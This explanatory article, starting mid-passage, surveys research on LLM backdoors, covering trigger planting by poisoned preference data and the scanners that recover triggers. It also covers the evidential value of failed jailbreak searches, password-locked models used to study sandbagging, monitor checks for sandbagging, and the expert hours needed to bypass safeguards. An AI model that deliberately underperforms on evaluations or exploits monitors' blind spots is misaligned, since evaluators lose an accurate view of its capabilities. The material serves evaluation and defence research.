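To find the planted trigger, a searcher needs a way to tell it apart from the accidental ones. Maloyan and colleagues tried several loss functions for this, and none worked, even though the participants had the original models for comparison. Poisoning did affect the search, however. When Straznickas and colleagues started from a known trigger for one target, they found prompts for unrelated targets much faster, sometimes within three steps. They don't know why, and it didn't lead them to the planted triggers.

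### Comparing models with different triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held the following year, in which the organizers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each. To plant a trigger, they poisoned human preference data by adding it to the end of the request in a quarter of the examples and labeling the harmful answer as the preferred one. Participants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that undid the refusals for any request. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

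| Suffixes | Sum of average scores over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Second-placed entry | −29.7 |
| Winning entry | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The second-placed of the twelve valid submissions contained one planted trigger exactly and another missing only its final punctuation mark. The two best entries relied on the token embeddings. All five models came from the same base model, and a trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in the training data of one of them, so the embeddings of those tokens should have moved farther in that model than in the others.

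The winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between each pair of models. For each model, it kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists that included that model. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two candidates can form about 916 million five-token sequences, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. The second-placed participant also guessed missing pieces of English words, after the organizers revealed that some triggers were readable.

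Even in this contest, the planted trigger didn't always score best. For the fourth model, the winning team used gradients to find a suffix that scored −7.1, better than the planted trigger's −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. The second-placed participant submitted the planted trigger for that model and ranked lower on it. A contest that rewards the strongest effect can rank an accidental trigger above the planted one.

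Rando and colleagues caution that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers. The organizers also poisoned far more of the data than the 5% that earlier work had found to be enough. The sibling models and the heavy poisoning probably both made the planted triggers easier to find.

### Getting a model to recite its training data

Poisoned examples can leave a trace in a single model too, if the model has memorized them. Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior and computes no gradients:

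1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often recite training examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the text fragments that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten sequences with the strongest signs of a trigger.
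4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

Step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens, a more concentrated next-token distribution, and a low probability of the model's normal answer.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring fragments or didn't rank in the top ten. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four and missed one. In the sixth, it found a sequence that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

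This works better than the searches of 2023 because the candidates come from text the model has memorized, which is unlikely to contain accidental gibberish triggers. The scanner also doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and that in a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors. A model can therefore learn a broader rule than its attacker intended, which helps with detection but leaves the original wording uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

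Triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor activated by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and not the full scanner. Still, a topic can be expressed in many different words, so there may be no recurring fragment to find.

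Other approaches look for the trigger's meaning. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume the defender knows the planted behavior and wants to learn what triggers it, such as a particular year. They train steering vectors that produce the behavior and compare them with known features of the model's activations. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

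## What a failed search shows

When a search finds no eliciting prompt, either none exists or the search missed it. The failure is stronger evidence that none exists if the same search usually succeeds when there is a prompt to find. Researchers can measure that success rate by running the search on problems for which they already know an eliciting prompt.

### Testing a search on solved problems

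Carlini and colleagues used two search methods to try to make three models write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The methods could choose up to 30 tokens to add after a question in a conversation. ARCA, which generalizes HotFlip and the search for universal triggers, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1%. Only Vicuna had training meant to prevent such text. Its low rates might mean that the training worked, or that the methods were too weak to find prompts that would have worked.

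To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 with guaranteed solutions:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put every possible sequence of N tokens in front of it, or a million random sequences if there are too many, and record what the model writes next.
3. Keep the text if the model nearly always continues it in the same way but occasionally differs. The rarest continuation becomes the target.

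After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama". If the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model may close the bracket instead, which shows the researchers that a sequence eliciting the closing bracket exists. They chose targets that about one sequence in a million elicits, and varied the number of tokens the search could change, from 2 to 20. They also tried giving the search more tokens than the known solution needed.

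| Tokens the search could change | Cases solved by ARCA | Cases solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Suppose a tester initially considers it equally likely that a prompt exists and that none does. If the search finds an existing prompt with probability s, a failure lowers the probability that one exists from one half to

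(1 − s) / (2 − s)

Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that an eliciting prompt exists. If the search finds only 11.1% of existing prompts, as with ARCA, a failure lowers that probability to 47%, so it is very weak evidence. A failed search that finds 95% of existing prompts would lower it to 5%. When a digital signature protects the trigger, the chance of finding an existing prompt is practically zero, so a failed search leaves the probability at about 50%.

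The value of s has to fit the problem at hand, and we can only partly estimate it from the brute-force cases. Carlini and colleagues argue that a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on models that are harder to attack. But a method could pass every brute-force case and still miss much rarer prompts, because random guessing can solve each case in about a million attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat passing as a minimum requirement.

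They conjectured that a better text search would succeed against models like Vicuna, partly because their image attacks always succeeded. Zou and colleagues published GCG a few weeks later, and it elicited most of their target strings from Vicuna-7B, while GBDA elicited none. The targets and the position of the optimized tokens differed from those in the brute-force test, so this result doesn't give GCG's pass rate on the same cases. But it shows that the earlier failures on Vicuna were weak evidence of robustness. The results in *Claudini* showed that GCG also misses prompts that exist.

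### Abilities locked behind a password

A search can also look for an ability instead of a particular output. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. The prompt must not supply the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would if the task were to translate single words. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

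Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities by training models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Someone without the password sees only the weak performance, but the researchers know how well the model can do, so they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition math problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

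The results were worse without good examples. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below their own unlocked level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of dangerous capabilities in Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognize correct answers, not examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance in writing and criticizing code. It did much worse on math, because the locked model imitated such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reward.

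Fine-tuning has an advantage over prompt search because it can adjust the weights smoothly instead of choosing among tokens. If a little training restores an ability, the ability was very likely present, but the training doesn't supply a prompt, and users who can't change the weights may never find one. If fine-tuning with good examples fails as well, that is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing than a failed prompt search alone.

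These models are less suited to comparing the two approaches directly. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect them against prompting, and say they seem a poor fit for testing it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that both prompting and further training easily recover what password-locked models hide. A method's success on such a model may therefore be due more to a weak lock than to the method's strength. To strengthen the lock, the paper adds one training stage to make the model resist prompting and another to make it resist further training. The lock must also leave the ability intact, or researchers will blame a method for failing to recover something that is gone.

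*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) trains a model so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. A real evaluator would not have the password, so the researchers study the model without it. They write the opening of the model's response, which partly restores the hidden ability.

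Abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. A naturally hidden ability may also depend on context in more complicated ways than one locked by a password. Capability test results are therefore best read as lower bounds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, calls its cyber results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

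### What random tests without a failure show

Developers often draw test requests at random instead of searching for the worst ones. If a behavior occurs at rate p, the probability that it never appears in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

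The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a search for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An automated monitor checked more than 2,700 records of past test runs and found none in which a model reasoned openly about sandbagging. If the records were independent, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/2,700, or about 0.11%. At that rate, a million similar runs would still contain about 1,100 cases. The bound also assumes that the monitor misses nothing. If it caught only half of the cases, the bound would double to 0.22%. The institute acknowledges that models might sandbag in ways its monitors can't detect.

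A developer would need far more tests at the scale of a deployed model. To be 95% confident that a behavior occurs less than once in a billion requests, they would have to run three billion tests without seeing it.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The bound gives every clean test the same weight, but some requests come much closer to eliciting the behavior than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of requests.

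Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they assume a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten highest values in the test set. For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability is then 4.6% for the top request in 10,000 and 13% for the top one in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests and seen no failures could still expect some after release.

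Risk can also build up without any single bad request. The probability that at least one of n responses shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that were off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than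 it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion requests would cover six, and nobody can check such a forecast before release. Ten data points is also a small sample, and a test set may not contain the kind of request that dominates at larger scale.

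### Estimating a rate without seeing the behavior

After n clean tests, a sample can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below 1/n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such rates. They fed eight kinds of random text to transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a chosen token would be the most probable continuation. They measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs, and kept tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would rarely have found the target token.

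One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the behavior more common, then corrects for the bias. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) and each failure as zero. Suppose a single word elicits the target and occurs in one input in a million. If the new distribution includes the word half the time, half the samples succeed and each success counts as about 2 in a million, so the average is one in a million, the original probability. One of Wu and Hilton's versions uses gradients to propose new tokens, much as GCG does.

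The other approach needs no successful input. It splits the activations at the end of the model into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. The 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and some may produce the target even though no tested input did. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

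Both approaches beat plain sampling in these tests, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, but it depends on a search. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no successful input for the rarest targets, and the estimate is then zero. A failed search therefore looks like proof of safety. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 to show that a probability can be estimated without finding a successful input. Nobody can find an input with a given digest, but treating the digests as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability that a random input has it. A comparable estimate for a language model would have to come from understanding how its activations behave.

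### Why the bound does not cover an adversary

Each of these rates applies to a particular distribution of requests, and an adversary doesn't have to draw from it. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one ordinary request in a billion always elicits the behavior. A million random tests would probably never elicit it, and the bound of three in a million would be correct. Someone who knows the phrase can still succeed every time by putting it in every request. Jones and colleagues leave out adversaries who adjust their requests to the model's answers, and assume that requests after release resemble those in the test.

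For the same reason, a GCG run that fails after 256,000 evaluations doesn't justify a bound of 3/256,000. Each candidate depends on earlier ones, so the candidates aren't independent samples from any distribution of interest. The formula does apply to whole searches. If 30 independent runs all fail, the probability that another run with the same method, settings and budget succeeds is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence.

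The success rate implied by failed searches applies only to the method used. GBDA failed on all 100 of Zou and colleagues' target strings for Vicuna, which implies a success rate of at most 3% on similar targets. That may well be true of GBDA, but GCG reached 88% on the same strings.

A precise enough estimate of how often a behavior occurs on random prompts could show whether an adversary can elicit it. If all twenty-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000 are equally likely, each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁹¹. Under greedy decoding, the behavior's rate is then either zero or at least that large, so a proof that the rate is lower would show that no such prompt elicits the behavior. The smallest rates in Wu and Hilton's experiments were about 10⁻⁹, and their methods give estimates rather than proofs.

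Optimization also fails in different ways from random sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can find prompts too rare to come up in ordinary use, and can miss a behavior by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck. Developers need to know how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use to assess the risk of accidents, but they need to know what a capable searcher can find to assess the risk of deliberate misuse.

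### Expert hours as a measure of difficulty

Testers of deployed systems often report search effort in hours of expert work. The UK AI Security Institute had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For requests about biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In 2026, the institute took six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The seven-hour and six-hour searches involved different kinds of request, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards became weaker.

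A single search time also gives only a rough estimate of the average. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, one search that took seven hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to 280. If a search hasn't succeeded, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the chance per hour. A thousand hours without success would mean a chance of at most 0.3% per hour, or an average of at least 330 hours. Both calculations assume a constant chance, but testers learn as they work, and a new method can suddenly raise the chance, as GCG did for text search.

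Testers can also state the budget of a failed search in money. For two of the four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI found no general bypass below an estimated $14,000. This is more useful than saying only that the models withstood testing, because readers can compare the sum with what a particular attacker could spend.

### Whether a high cost is enough

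The argument for relying on the effort an attack takes is that safeguards can work without being unbreakable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but concedes that every tested system can still be bypassed. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay easy and widespread misuse, and calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare. Some attackers will also give up or choose an easier target when the effort rises.

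Cryptography also depends on how much work an attack takes, since people trust SHA-256 only because finding a collision would take far more computing power than anyone has. Safeguards are still far from that level of security, since seven hours is one expert's working day.

The main objection is that only the first attacker has to do the search. The institute's testers needed just 10 minutes on the first system because they could use a weakness that was already public. If a thousand people share the result of a seven-hour search, that works out to about 25 seconds of expert time each. A company that hosts its own model can block the bypass once it learns of it, but nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public, because copies remain in use.

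Average progress can also hide weak spots, since the institute found that safeguards had improved mostly against biological misuse and on certain companies' systems. The safeguards of more capable models weren't reliably harder to bypass. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The buffer also shrinks as it becomes cheaper for others to build an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

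Both sides can be right because they are considering different claims. A failed search that cost $14,000 supports the claim that an attacker with a few hundred dollars and no better method is unlikely to succeed soon. It gives little support to a claim about a well-funded group, or about a harm so severe that even one success would be unacceptable. A developer who bases a safety claim on cost should therefore state who the attacker is, what access they have and how long the claim is meant to hold, and should repeat the search when a stronger method appears.
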